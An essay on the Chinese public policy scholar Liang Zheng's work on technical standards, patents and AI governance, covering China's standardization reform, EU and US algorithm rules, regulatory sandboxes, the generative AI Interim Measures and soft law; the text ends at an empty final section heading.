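# Liang Zheng's research on AI governance, standards and data policy

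## From standards and innovation policy to AI governance

Liang Zheng (梁正; Liang is the surname) is a Chinese public policy scholar who studies the governance of artificial intelligence. Liang is a professor at Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management in Beijing and holds posts at two research institutes there. Before turning to AI, Liang spent more than a decade studying patents, technical standards and the research centres that foreign companies run in China. A technical standard is an agreed document that sets terms, measurements, tests or procedures for a technology, such as the dimensions of a plug or the format of a phone signal. Much of Liang's early work is about who gets to write standards and who profits from them.

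Liang began studying economics at Nankai University in Tianjin in 1993 and earned a doctorate there in 2003, according to an older Tsinghua University staff profile, *Liang Zheng*. Liang became a postdoctoral researcher at Tsinghua the same year and began teaching in 2006. The current profile, I-AIIG's *LIANG Zheng*, lists a year at MIT as a Fulbright scholar (2012) and membership of the expert group of the Sino-US Innovation Dialogue (2015–2018), through which China and the United States discussed innovation policy. The two governments disagreed over Liang's specialities. The economist Dieter Ernst puts standards, intellectual property and government procurement at the centre of the conflict (Ernst, in *Toward Greater Pragmatism*).

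Liang is deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (CISTP), which studies research and innovation policy. Liang also works at the newer Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which studies how countries might govern AI together and hosts international forums on the subject. I-AIIG has one dean and two vice deans, one of whom is Liang. The Chinese title, 副院长, also translates as "deputy director", which explains some of the confusion in English. Some pages are out of date. Georgetown University's *Liang Zheng*, for example, still lists Liang as an associate professor. The Chinese titles accompanying an interview with the state broadcaster CGTN (2024) include one more post, director of an AI governance research centre.

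Professors in such institutes often both work for the government and write about it. Liang did research for the 12th and 13th Five-Year Plans, worked on projects commissioned by ministries, and represented China at meetings of the OECD and of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Such advisers supply studies and comments, but officials make the decisions. Liang's articles are therefore not statements of Chinese policy, and Liang has criticised China's policy on standards quite sharply.

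### Laws, rules and standards

China's statutes come from the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee. The full Congress passes basic laws on matters such as crime and civil affairs, and the Standing Committee passes most others, as China Justice Observer explains in *China Amends Legislation Law*. The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below statutes. Departmental rules, which are binding regulations issued by one or more ministries, rank below the State Council's regulations. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) describes how a bill to amend the law on law-making would let more bodies issue departmental rules.

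Much of China's AI regulation consists of departmental rules, which do not need a vote in the legislature. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content and data, leads most of them. It is both a state regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission. Its best-known AI rule is the Interim Measures, which have covered generative AI services offered to the public since 15 August 2023.

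China has a separate statute for standards, the Standardization Law. It lists five kinds of standard, and only national standards can be compulsory (China Justice Observer, *Standardization Law*).

| Kind of standard | Who issues it | Must firms follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| National, mandatory | The State Council or a body it authorises | Yes |
| National, recommended | The national standardization agency | No |
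| Industry | Ministries | No |
| Local | Provincial and some city governments | No |
| Group | Associations and industry alliances | No, unless they agree to |
| Enterprise | A single company | Only the company itself |

Hard law means rules that state bodies make and enforce. Soft law means norms that shape conduct without state enforcement, such as ethical codes, industry pledges and voluntary standards.

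Chinese standards can be binding or non-binding. In 1999 copyright officials told the Supreme People's Court that mandatory standards have the character of regulations and recommended ones do not, according to *标准著作权保护基本问题* (2018), slides on copyright in standards from CAMET, China's urban rail association. But a recommended standard becomes binding once a law or contract requires compliance with it. Liang discussed soft law directly in a 2024 article on generative AI.

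### Patents and the firms that hold them

Patent holders can earn a great deal of money from standards, because when a standard requires a patented invention, every manufacturer that follows it owes the owner a royalty. IP-Watch, in *China Leads Developing Country Push for Balance in IP and Standards* (2007), reported that Chinese companies were struggling with these payments. China's planned response included forming its own patent pools and taking a bigger part in drafting standards.

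In *A Tale of Two Cities* (2009), Liang and Xue used patent records to try to measure how far behind Chinese firms were. Xue Lan was then director of CISTP and is now dean of I-AIIG.

China grants three kinds of patent. Invention patents cover new technical solutions and must pass a substantive examination. Utility models, which cover a product's shape or structure, and designs, which cover its appearance, do not require one. Liang and Xue found that Chinese applicants had filed more than 99 percent of utility models and 93 percent of designs since 1985, while foreign applicants mostly filed for invention patents. By the end of 2004, 652 companies affiliated with China's 500 biggest corporations had filed 16,109 invention applications, a third of them from Huawei. The equivalent sample from the Fortune Global 500 had filed 108,747.

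Owners pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force, so the share still in force gives a rough idea of what patents are worth. By the end of 2007, that share was 66 percent for Chinese-held invention patents and 80 percent for foreign-held ones. For designs, it was 35 percent for Chinese-held patents and 66 percent for foreign-held ones. Liang and Xue also take the lower success rate of Chinese invention applications as a sign of poor quality. That rate calls for caution because it compares all grants to date with all applications to date. Chinese applications had multiplied in the preceding few years, so many were probably still awaiting a decision.

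About 96 percent of the multinationals' patent applications in China were based on an earlier filing abroad, most likely in the company's home country. Liang and Xue infer that these firms did the research elsewhere and patented it in China once they saw a market worth defending. Chinese applicants had different incentives, because from 2000 central and local governments paid subsidies and bonuses for patent applications and used patents to judge publicly funded projects. Patent counts therefore depend on policy as well as inventiveness, and Liang and Xue accept that filing behaviour may not reflect real innovation.

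In a companion article, *The evolution of China's IPR system*, Liang and Xue (2010) argue that foreign patents hindered local firms but also forced some of them to find new ways to innovate. Huawei is the main case in the 2009 study. Cisco sued it for patent infringement, and the two settled in 2004 after 20 months. The suit pushed Huawei to draw up a patent strategy. Huawei also set up a research department of more than 1,000 people and joined 83 standards organisations.

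### Who writes the standards, and who gains

In Liang's fullest early statement on standards, *Beyond Government Control of China's Standardization System*, Wang and Liang (2016) argue that the state should give up a large part of its role. It would be a mistake to credit the argument to Liang alone, because Wang Ping, the first author, worked at the China National Institute of Standardization, a state body, and had been publishing on the subject since at least 2003.

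Wang and Liang trace the state's interest in standards back to the First Emperor of Qin, who unified weights and measures. Under the planned economy after 1949, the government wrote every standard and made them all compulsory. The Standardization Law of 1988 separated mandatory standards from recommended ones and gave companies some freedom. From 1993, the authorities told drafters to rely mainly on international and advanced foreign standards. Wang and Liang think this was a smart choice for a latecomer because standards contain technical knowledge, and a country that adopts them acquires some of that knowledge through trade. After 2000, ministries began trying to get Chinese technology into national and international standards.

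Foreign companies opposed some of China's standards policies, most notoriously WAPI, an encryption standard for wireless networks that China approved in May 2003 (Gibson 2007, in *Globalization and the Technology Standards Game*). Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, attributes its failure to strong objections from foreign players in the market. Wang and Liang regard WAPI as an extreme case and think most Chinese projects accepted international licensing rules. They also cite the 2009 draft rules on patents in national standards, which set licence fees far below the usual level. Multinationals protested, more than 2,000 pages of comments came from the United States, and the final provisions appeared only in 2013.

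Formally, expert committees wrote the standards. The national agency had 537 such committees when Wang and Liang were writing, but state institutes and associations close to government often ran their secretariats. Ministries and local governments also issued standards. According to Wang and Liang, ministries served the interests of the large state-owned enterprises they controlled, while local governments protected the local market and their biggest taxpayers. The national agency lacked the standing to overrule either, so competing standards accumulated.

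They saw the results when they investigated LED lighting between 2012 and 2014. About a dozen industry alliances had appeared, each with its own government backing. The alliances refused to recognise one another, and some barred outsiders from their meetings. Companies and testing organisations complained that certain local governments were using alliance standards to protect local producers, and other local governments were considering retaliation. Drawing on more than sixty interviews in 2012, Breznitz and Murphree similarly report in *Technology standards in China* that bureaucratic infighting often undermined Chinese standards.

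Wang and Liang propose that ministries and local governments withdraw entirely from voluntary standards. A commission with members from industry, consumer groups, research institutions and government would decide on voluntary national standards, and the participants would pay for most of the work. The state would concentrate on mandatory standards, where safety, health and the environment are at stake.

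They acknowledge that many people in China doubt Chinese industry can organise itself like this. In response, they cite CSA, an LED alliance that wrote an interface standard for street-light modules in thirteen months. A little over a year later, more than 30 companies had begun making modules to fit. The example is thin support for a national reform, because every level of government wanted LED lighting to succeed, and the paper's worst examples of official meddling come from the same industry. CSA makes it plausible that Chinese firms can write a good standard quickly, but it gives little indication of how they would behave in an industry without official patrons.

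### What the 2017 law changed

The government was already moving in this direction. In March 2015 the State Council acknowledged in its plan for reforming standardization, *深化标准化工作改革方案* (2015), that the existing system no longer suited a market economy, and it opened standard-setting to associations and alliances. Wang and Liang welcomed the plan but thought it didn't go far enough, because ministries and local governments kept control of voluntary standards. They also disliked the proposal to merge all mandatory standards into a single national set, because they expected officials who lost power over mandatory standards to hold on more tightly to voluntary ones.

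The Standing Committee passed a revised Standardization Law in November 2017, with one vote against (NPC Observer, *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*). Work on the revision had started in 2002 but dragged on because the parties disagreed about how to run the system, according to CAMET (2018). That fits Wang and Liang's view that the government was the main obstacle to reform. The law gave group standards the legal footing Wang and Liang had asked for. It went against them on their other two points, since ministries and local governments still issue recommended standards and mandatory standards are now national. The reform plan came out ten months before their paper, so Wang and Liang are better seen as participants in a debate than as the source of the policy.

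The debate has since turned to China's influence abroad. Sun Zhenmin (2025), in *中国参与国际标准的全球治理*, finds that China has gained influence in international standards bodies by linking its domestic system to theirs. In cyberspace governance, however, Sun Ruochen, Zhang Lei and colleagues (2024), in *技术标准推动网络空间治理研究*, still list a weak international voice among China's problems, along with poor coordination between technical standards and legislation.

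By then Liang was applying the language of standards to AI. Some companies complained that rules would slow them down, but Liang told CGTN that the industry would run a greater risk without a red line, and that "regulations or standards" help it develop better. This was a change of emphasis from 2016, when Wang and Liang mostly wanted officials to step back. The change was partly due to the technology. Liang called large models a "black box" with emergent abilities that scientists cannot yet explain. But Wang and Liang had always left safety to the state, and in the interview Liang treated AI largely as a safety problem.

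## Lessons from Europe and America on algorithms, data and sandboxes, 2021–2022

In 2022 Liang, Zeng Xiong and Zhang Hui published two articles in the Chinese journal *E-Government* (电子政务) on what China could learn from foreign AI rules. Zeng is the first author of both. The July article, *欧美算法治理实践的新发展与我国算法综合治理框架的构建*, compares how Europe and the United States govern algorithms and proposes a framework for China. The September article, *欧盟人工智能的规制路径及其对我国的启示*, draws lessons from the EU's AI Act, then still a European Commission proposal. Later works cite the articles for their judgements on Europe, but those citations don't detail the recommendations for China.

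### Rules for algorithms

In this debate, "algorithm" usually means the part of a program that ranks, recommends, sets prices or makes decisions. In *国内外算法治理研究的主题比较与发展趋势*, Zhang Tao and Wang Zheng (2024) name two practices that gave algorithms a bad reputation in China: companies illegally harvested personal data, and platforms used what they knew about regular customers to charge them more.

In September 2021 the Cyberspace Administration and eight other bodies issued guidance on the "comprehensive governance" of algorithms. A departmental rule on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, Sheehan (2022) thought the documents of those months finally gave China's AI policy some substance. The July article uses the official phrase "comprehensive governance" in its title, so it looks like advice on a programme already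 under way.

The July piece notes that the European Commission began with policy advice and ethical guidelines and only later moved to law with penalties. *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* (Zeng, Liang and Zhang, 2024), a later article on soft law by the same three authors, cites the piece and returns to this point. The Commission published a policy paper on AI in April 2018, ethics guidelines a year later and the proposed AI Act in April 2021. A regulator who works in this order can find the mistakes in a guideline before anyone faces a fine for breaking it. But the dates alone don't show that the guidelines improved the law.

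The United States followed no such sequence. Karman Lucero, in *美国算法治理政策与实施进路*, describes a decentralised system in which federal, state and local agencies, courts, companies and non-profit groups each deal with part of the problem. Zeng, Liang and Zhang call the American approach management-based regulation, in which companies write their own plans and internal rules to meet a public goal, with help from documents such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework. They think this gives companies more room but needs audits or certification to reduce the risk of regulatory capture, in which officials end up serving the companies they oversee.

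*算法行政问责的机制与评估* (2024) examines 40 European and American policies on governments' own use of algorithms and sorts them into eight kinds of accountability mechanism, including impact assessments, audits, procurement rules and outright bans. It finds that the policies supply too little information, allow too little hard questioning and give officials weak incentives to comply. A country that adopted all eight mechanisms could therefore end up with the same gaps.

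Zeng, Liang and Zhang make a similar complaint about China. The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms encourages industry bodies to write standards and discipline their members, but the authors say this clause is idling (空转) because nobody has designed a way to carry it out. They don't object to the rule itself or ask for a stricter one.

### The AI Act's four tiers

The AI Act is an example of risk-based regulation, in which obligations grow with the harm a system could do. As Zeng, Liang and Zhang explain, regulators rank activities by the probability and effects of harm, and they don't try to eliminate risk because that would cost too much and distract them from more serious problems. The proposed Act had four tiers of risk.

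| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A government system that scores citizens on their social behaviour | A ban |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Checks before sale, then monitoring |
| Limited risk | A customer service chatbot | A duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No new duties |

Most of the Act's requirements apply to the high-risk tier, which covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and AI in certain sensitive fields, such as hiring and education. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee it.

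Zhang Guangwei's *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示* (2024) cites the September article for the view that the Act leans towards regulation, despite its measures to help innovators, and may to some extent limit the AI industry. By 2024 Zeng, Liang and Zhang were also worried about generative AI. The Act's risk tiers work only if a regulator can say what a system is for, but the same model can draft a school essay or a phishing email. They argue that nobody can list every use in advance, so a method that judges risk by use may fail.

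They were right that four tiers were not enough. The Act that the European Parliament approved in March 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Negotiators had settled the text in December 2023, but the 2024 article criticises the tiers without discussing those rules, so its criticism fits the 2021 proposal better than the finished law.

It is harder to say whether the Act has limited the industry. The law came into force in August 2024, its bans began to apply in February 2025, and most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026. In June 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the duties for two classes of high-risk system, according to East China University of Political Science and Law's *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告* (2026), a guide for Chinese companies. The guide also advises companies to prepare for late standards and tougher enforcement at the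 same time. Late standards are a serious problem because the Act sets broad duties and relies largely on technical standards to turn them into requirements that engineers can test.

Another report on the same Shanghai government platform, *欧盟人工智能监管体制研究报告* (2026), has a chapter on excessive regulation that attributes higher compliance costs to strict rules and describes problems with enforcement and with fitting the Act to other laws. This is consistent with the 2022 warning but doesn't prove it, because companies don't yet have to comply with the postponed duties. Any damage so far would have to come from the cost of preparing for them or from the parts of the Act already in force.

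Other Chinese scholars have also become more selective about what to borrow from Europe. *人工智能监管的路径选择* (2024) recommends that China combine a horizontal law covering every sector with vertical rules for particular uses. *欧盟《人工智能法》的实施压力与规则外溢* (2026) argues that the Act is too complex, and too dependent on capable authorities, to serve as a template for other countries. It suggests that China instead adopt individual tools, such as risk-based rules, phased introduction and sandboxes.

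Scholars also disagree about the comparison with America. Shen, Gong and Gong (2024), in *欧盟与美国的人工智能治理模式比较与对中国的政策启示*, draw a simple contrast between European hard law, which puts ethics first, and American soft rules, which put technology first. Ling and Ma (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, identify three models. They see the EU as a strict parent and the United States as a night watchman, and they place China with Britain in a third group, where the regulator acts as a partner to industry. They base this classification on courts and local experiments as well as legislation.

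### How a regulatory sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which firms test a new product under limited or adjusted rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* says sandboxes usually combine regulatory oversight with reduced enforcement. Britain's financial regulator set up the first sandbox in 2015, and China began its own financial trials in 2019. In April 2022 five Chinese government departments, including the State Administration for Market Regulation, announced a sandbox for cars.

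To enter a sandbox, a company proposes something to test, and the regulator decides whether it qualifies and on what terms. The car trial covered systems that sense a vehicle's surroundings and make driving decisions, autonomous driving, and over-the-air updates, which change a car's software remotely. Li (2022), in *Sandbox to assess car intelligent functions*, reports that companies could test functions already available in mass-produced vehicles.

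Car companies then had up to 24 months of supervised testing, during which regulators would watch the tests and give feedback where necessary. Teslas and cars from the Chinese maker Nio had already crashed with driver assistance on, and it was often hard to establish who was at fault. Manufacturers had also fixed more than 2.9 million recalled vehicles by over-the-air update in the previous year, as Li notes, so the software under test could change after the car was sold.

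For the last step, leaving the sandbox, Zhang Guangwei proposes that China have an independent body certify and audit each AI product at the end of its trial. The regulator would then approve the product as it stands, approve it subject to changes, or refuse it. The regulator and the company would also write a joint report, so that others could learn from the trial and the company couldn't stay in the sandbox indefinitely.

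This model of exit doesn't suit the car trial very well. Sandboxes usually come before a product reaches the market and end with a decision on whether to allow it in, but many of the car functions were already on the road. The administration said its main aim was to guide companies to "look for problems, improve designs and cut risks", which is closer to a supervised search for defects than to a temporary exemption from the rules.

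European governments have tested a wide range of products in AI sandboxes. Spain's trial, which began in April 2023, tests high-risk systems in eight fields, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and education. Switzerland's includes driverless farm machinery and software that corrects homework. Lü, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *静态到敏捷*, compare AI sandboxes in nine countries and find that they differ on basic matters, such as their legal authority and the limits on which rules they may relax. Because of these differences, the success of one sandbox is only weak evidence that another will work.

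Liang's position on sandboxes is unclear. Zhang Guangwei cites the September 2022 article for the view that the EU's Act remained restrictive despite its sandbox provisions, so the article evidently took those provisions into account. But a search found no text by Liang specifically about sandboxes. The 2024 article praises experimental, easily revised rules but doesn't mention sandboxes, so it isn't an endorsement of them.

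### Objections to sandboxes

Liability is the most awkward problem. Under the draft of the AI Act that Zhang Guangwei analyses, a developer who follows the sandbox's terms and the regulator's guidance escapes administrative fines but must still compensate third parties for any harm the test causes. Zhang Guangwei fears that this will put companies off and suggests temporary exemptions from liability. But if a car on trial injures a pedestrian and the manufacturer owes nothing, the pedestrian bears the loss from an experiment they never agreed to join. Relief from fines is much easier to defend because it doesn't reduce the victim's compensation.

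Sandboxes can also distort competition. If entry is too easy and the terms are too generous, companies may join mainly to avoid rules that bind their rivals, which economists call regulatory arbitrage, but terms that are too strict give companies no reason to apply. Zhang Guangwei reports that more than 800 firms had used the British sandbox by October 2023 and that they brought products to market about 40 percent faster on average. This suggests the benefits can be large, though some of the gain may reflect that the firms admitted were better prepared than most.

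Reusing personal data in a sandbox is a further difficulty, because the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, stops organisations from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. The AI Act lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data for important public interests, such as public safety, under strict safeguards. European data protection authorities asked legislators to make the limits clearer. Zhang Guangwei adds that a developer who mishandles data might face penalties under both laws.

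Generative AI makes such trials harder to design because a sandbox needs boundaries and a general-purpose model has few. Luo and Hong, in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, note that Chinese research on sandboxes has concentrated on finance. Zhang Guangwei proposes a separate sandbox for each industry, with its own goals. That could work for a car or a loan product, but with a general-purpose model it raises the same problem that Zeng, Liang and Zhang found in the risk tiers, because somebody has to decide in advance what the system is for.

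### Data: protection, sharing and export

Zeng, Liang and Zhang make their clearest statements on data in the 2024 article, and these mostly concern protection. They describe two ways personal information gets into a large model. Developers collect text from the web with automated crawlers and may train on sensitive material if they don't clean it first. They may also use what people type into chatbots for further training. People can give away personal details this way without realising it, and they can also give away what Chinese law calls "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest.

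The authors regard China's main internet and data statutes, including the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, as a basically complete framework, and they don't ask for a new data law in response. They think China lacked a law specifically about AI. They also criticise a mismatch between a rule on car data and the national standards on biometrics.

The 2024 article observes that large platforms have data and computing power that nobody else can match, and that this could let them monopolise large models. It does not propose making platforms share their data. On data export, it says only that data moves between jurisdictions and that this complicates regulation. It takes no position on which data should leave China or who should approve the transfer. Liang may have answered these questions elsewhere.

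Zhang Guangwei makes more specific proposals about training data, but these are not evidence of Liang's views. Chinese law gives companies few ways to use personal information without consent, and they can rarely get consent from everyone in a large dataset. Zhang suggests that developers anonymise the information and pay for their use of public sources. Zhang also suggests that the National Data Administration, a new government agency, clarify when developers may train on personal information that is already public. The Interim Measures left that question to existing privacy law.

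## Generative AI since 2023: connecting standards and voluntary codes to law

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, became urgent for Chinese regulators after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft rule in April 2023 and issued the final Interim Measures with six other government bodies in July. Liang's main work on the subject is about the voluntary standards, pledges and company codes that accompany such rules, and how the law could give them more weight.

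### What the Interim Measures cover

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in China, including through an interface that other companies build on. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The Measures therefore don't cover a bank that runs a chatbot for its own staff or a laboratory that only trains a model, whatever its size, though other laws on data and cybersecurity still apply.

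Providers must obtain training data lawfully, respect intellectual property, and get consent to use personal information unless another law exempts them. They are responsible for what their models produce. Providers that find illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of the algorithm with regulators. Most penalties come from existing statutes. Where no statute sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

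The April draft was much stricter. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, note that it lacked the exemption for research and internal use. It also required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee because models sometimes generate false statements. The final text asks only for effective measures to improve accuracy. Regulators also dropped a requirement to check users' real identities and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content. Duan and colleagues write that the regulators also deleted the duty to stop illegal output on discovering it, but Article 14 of the final text contains that duty.

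### Red lines and black boxes

In the March 2024 interview with CGTN, Liang didn't explain why an industry without a red line would run a greater risk. Perhaps companies invest more when they know what would get a product banned, or perhaps one bad accident would bring much harsher rules for the whole industry. Either way, companies must be able to comply, and every chatbot would have violated the April draft's duty of accuracy daily.

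Liang also argued that a model nobody can explain might act against people, which Liang called an "uncontrollable risk." Liang compared reasoning with such a system to telling a monkey what it should do. Since you can't communicate with it, Liang said, "You can only put it in the zoo or make some restrictions compulsorily."

The comparison is a good argument for compulsory limits, but it fits the Interim Measures rather badly. A zoo confines the animal before visitors arrive, whereas the Measures don't apply to a model until its owner offers it to the public. Most of the duties they impose also concern content, privacy and intellectual property. Anyone who takes the uncontrollable risk seriously would want rules for training and internal testing too, which Liang didn't propose in the interview.

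Others have since given the phrase "red line" a more exact meaning. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of human control. A model that crosses a red line can face limits on further development or release, while crossing a lower "yellow line" triggers extra protection and oversight. The framework covers the stage that the Measures leave out. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe it as a voluntary model for developers.

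### Why hard law needs help

Zeng, Liang and Zhang begin their case for soft law in the June 2024 article with the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than regulators can write rules. ChatGPT gained over a million registered users within days and 100 million active users within two months, so a harm could spread widely before a legislature began to debate it.

They also find faults in hard law that faster lawmaking wouldn't fix. Officials write it from the top down, without enough of the knowledge that companies and users have. Officials must also decide in advance who owes which duty, which is hard when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the product. The black box makes accountability difficult too, because if nobody can trace how a model arrived at a false statement, it is difficult to say who should answer for it.

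The Interim Measures don't fit the argument about speed well, because they are hard law yet went from public draft to taking effect in about four months. The argument fits a statute like the EU's AI Act much better, since that took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Still, the Chinese regulators moved fast partly by leaving detail for later. For example, the Measures provide for graded supervision but leave the responsible departments to write the grading rules afterwards.

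For Zeng, Liang and Zhang, a ministry's guideline can be soft law if the state doesn't enforce it, while a vague clause in an enforceable regulation is still hard law. They describe three ways in which soft law can help hard law:

- As a forerunner, it prepares the way for a statute, and legislators can later adopt its contents.
- As a trial run, it lets people discover a rule's faults while the rule is still easy to change.
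- As a supplement, it fills in details that a general law leaves open.

They sort China's soft law on AI into five kinds.

| Kind of soft law | Example |
|---|---|
| National policy documents | Ethical norms for AI, 2021 |
| Industry and technical standards | A procedure for labelling machine-learning data |
| Pacts and guides from industry associations | A pact on algorithms in internet services, 2021 |
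| Joint appeals | An appeal by 26 organisations on copyright in training data, 2023 |
| Company codes and platform rules | Rules on AI-generated content from the video app Douyin, 2023 |

The labelling of AI-generated content shows how soft and hard law can alternate. The Interim Measures required providers to label images and video. Douyin and other platforms then wrote their own labelling rules and built tools to apply them, and Zeng, Liang and Zhang expected national standards to draw on this practice. Zhong (2026) reports in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* that a national rule has required both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata since September 2025. It is unclear how much the platforms' practice shaped that rule. Zhong also reports that many AI-generated videos and posts still carry no label.

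### Four weaknesses

The first weakness Zeng, Liang and Zhang identify is that soft and hard law are often inconsistent. China has more than forty national standards on biometrics, the measurement of bodily features that identify a person. They cover faces, fingerprints, hand outlines, blood vessels, irises, voiceprints and DNA. A 2021 rule on car data covers fingerprints, voiceprints, faces and heart rhythm. A carmaker that records a driver's heart rhythm is therefore handling biometric data under the rule but not under the standards.

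The authors object that the rule widens the range of biometric data that companies may collect. But if the rule restricts the collection of everything on its list, a longer list gives drivers more protection. The rule's list does differ from the standards bodies' list, but removing heart rhythm from the rule could leave drivers worse off. The standards bodies could add it to their list instead.

The second weakness is that nobody properly supervises the drafting of soft law. Companies may use a standard to keep out new competitors. Zeng, Liang and Zhang call China's standards organisations "semi-governmental" (半政府) and say that ministries lead most of the drafting. Participants often settle a text within their own professional circle and ask for public comments only after finishing a draft. Small firms have little say but must compete under rules that their larger rivals helped write. Wang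 and Liang made much the same complaint about officials and standards in 2016.

The third weakness of soft law is that it can itself be unlawful. In July 2023 China's car industry association and sixteen carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, signed a pledge to keep competition fair. In one clause, they promised not to disrupt the market with "abnormal prices", which buyers could read as an agreement not to undercut one another. After public criticism, the association withdrew the clause, saying it was contrary to the spirit of the Anti-Monopoly Law. AI companies could easily write a similar pledge about the price of using their models.

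Weak enforcement is the last problem. Zeng, Liang and Zhang cite a 2021 Arizona State University survey that found 634 soft-law programmes on AI worldwide, 90 percent of which dated from 2017 to 2019. Sixty percent, or about 380, didn't publicly list any means of enforcement, though some of these may have had private arrangements. The survey came before ChatGPT, so it is better evidence about the first wave of AI ethics codes than about today's.

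The Chinese evidence is less systematic but points the same way. The authors found no published ethics cases or transparency reports from the committees at Megvii, a facial recognition company, or at Tencent and Alibaba. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a committee does useful work in private or exists for publicity, which is why the authors worry about "ethics washing".

### The proposed remedies

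Zeng, Liang and Zhang want legislators to turn soft rules into law once those rules have matured. They ask China to speed up AI legislation and give ethics reviews a legal basis. They also say that where a good national standard exists, a statute should cite its terms and technical measures instead of inventing new ones.

They would also open the drafting of soft law to more participants. Associations, companies and standards bodies would file their texts with the regulator, which would check them for conflicts with the law and have unlawful provisions changed or repealed. Association codes would also go through a competition review, which might have identified the carmakers' pricing clause before anyone signed it.

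For enforcement, the paper proposes that companies set up ethics committees and publish their cases along with a yearly transparency report. A supplier could declare that its system meets a code, or an outside body could audit and certify it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international engineering association, was developing separate marks for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. Breaking a code would damage a company's reputation, and companies that follow one might receive lighter penalties if they later break the law.

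These measures differ a good deal in strength. A supplier's own declaration is easy to make but weak evidence, so certification by an independent body looks more useful. Lighter penalties for companies that join a code would give them a strong reason to do so, but the code would then affect how the state punishes people and would no longer be entirely soft law.

There is a more serious tension between the criticism of standards bodies and the proposal to cite their standards. Citation would give legal force to texts that large firms and officials may have written among themselves, so the drafting would have to improve first. The filing system also gives regulators more influence over voluntary codes, although the authors already think the state is too prominent in standard-setting. They recognize some of this danger and warn officials against using soft law to regulate firmly while avoiding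 the normal lawmaking procedure.

### Does China rely mainly on soft law?

Zeng, Liang and Zhang write that China has no law devoted to AI and governs it mainly through soft law. Their own definition makes the second claim hard to accept. The Interim Measures are hard law, because seven state bodies issued them and regulators can suspend a service that violates them. The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms is also hard law, including the clause on industry self-discipline that the authors describe as idling.

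Liu and Yang (2026), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that hard law dominates and that China needs more soft law, especially for fast-moving technologies. Of the 42 Chinese policy texts they analysed from January 2017 to April 2024, 22 (52 percent) were laws and regulations, nine were plans, six were standards and five were sets of principles or initiatives.

The margin is so small that moving two texts from one group to the other would reverse it. Liu and Yang also searched official websites, which is a poor way to find company codes and association pacts. Their sample includes general data laws as well as rules specific to AI, and they find that soft law dominates among texts on AI governance as a whole. China has a great deal of soft law on AI, but binding rules determine whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

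Voluntary standards increasingly supply the content of those binding rules. In April 2025 China issued a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues explain that it covers 31 categories of risk and sets criteria for the assessments that certain services need before release. Providers may in principle ignore a recommended standard, but ignoring this one would be unwise because it describes how to pass a compulsory assessment. This arrangement is close to the link between standards and law that Zeng, Liang and Zhang wanted, although it came without a new statute.

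Pledges have progressed less. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models' safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for help with cyberattacks but hasn't published the results. The 2024 article's criticism of undisclosed ethics reviews therefore still applies to some of the most important tests.

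### Jiang's case for distributed governance

In *分布式AI治理* (2025), Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, puts much more faith in voluntary rules. Jiang argues that governments keep repeating principles they can't put into practice, because regulators understand a particular use of AI less well than the people involved in it, have weaker incentives than the companies, and write rules more slowly than the technology changes. Jiang's alternative is "distributed governance", in which many groups of companies, users and engineers agree on their own rules and use technical tools to check that members follow them.

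Jiang's best example is a dispute over Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant. In early 2025 its terms gave Tencent a permanent, irrevocable and free licence to use whatever users uploaded or generated. Users protested, and Tencent revised the terms three times between 1 and 5 March. It recognised the users' rights in their content and by default stopped using that content to improve its models. According to Jiang, the government said nothing throughout.

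The episode shows that public pressure can work within days, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Users could read the offending clause, it affected them directly, and they could easily switch to another chatbot. A person whose face appears in someone else's fake video has none of these advantages. Jiang accepts that the state must punish malicious uses, require companies to be open about their algorithms and protect people who lose their jobs to AI.

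Jiang agrees with Liang's group about the faults of hard law but wants something different from soft law. Zeng, Liang and Zhang want regulators to review voluntary codes and legislators to adopt the good ones. Jiang expects many sets of rules to coexist indefinitely, with some becoming law and others replacing laws that fail. Jiang's approach leaves more room for experiment but gives people less protection when they deal with a company outside any good scheme.

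### The debate over an AI statute

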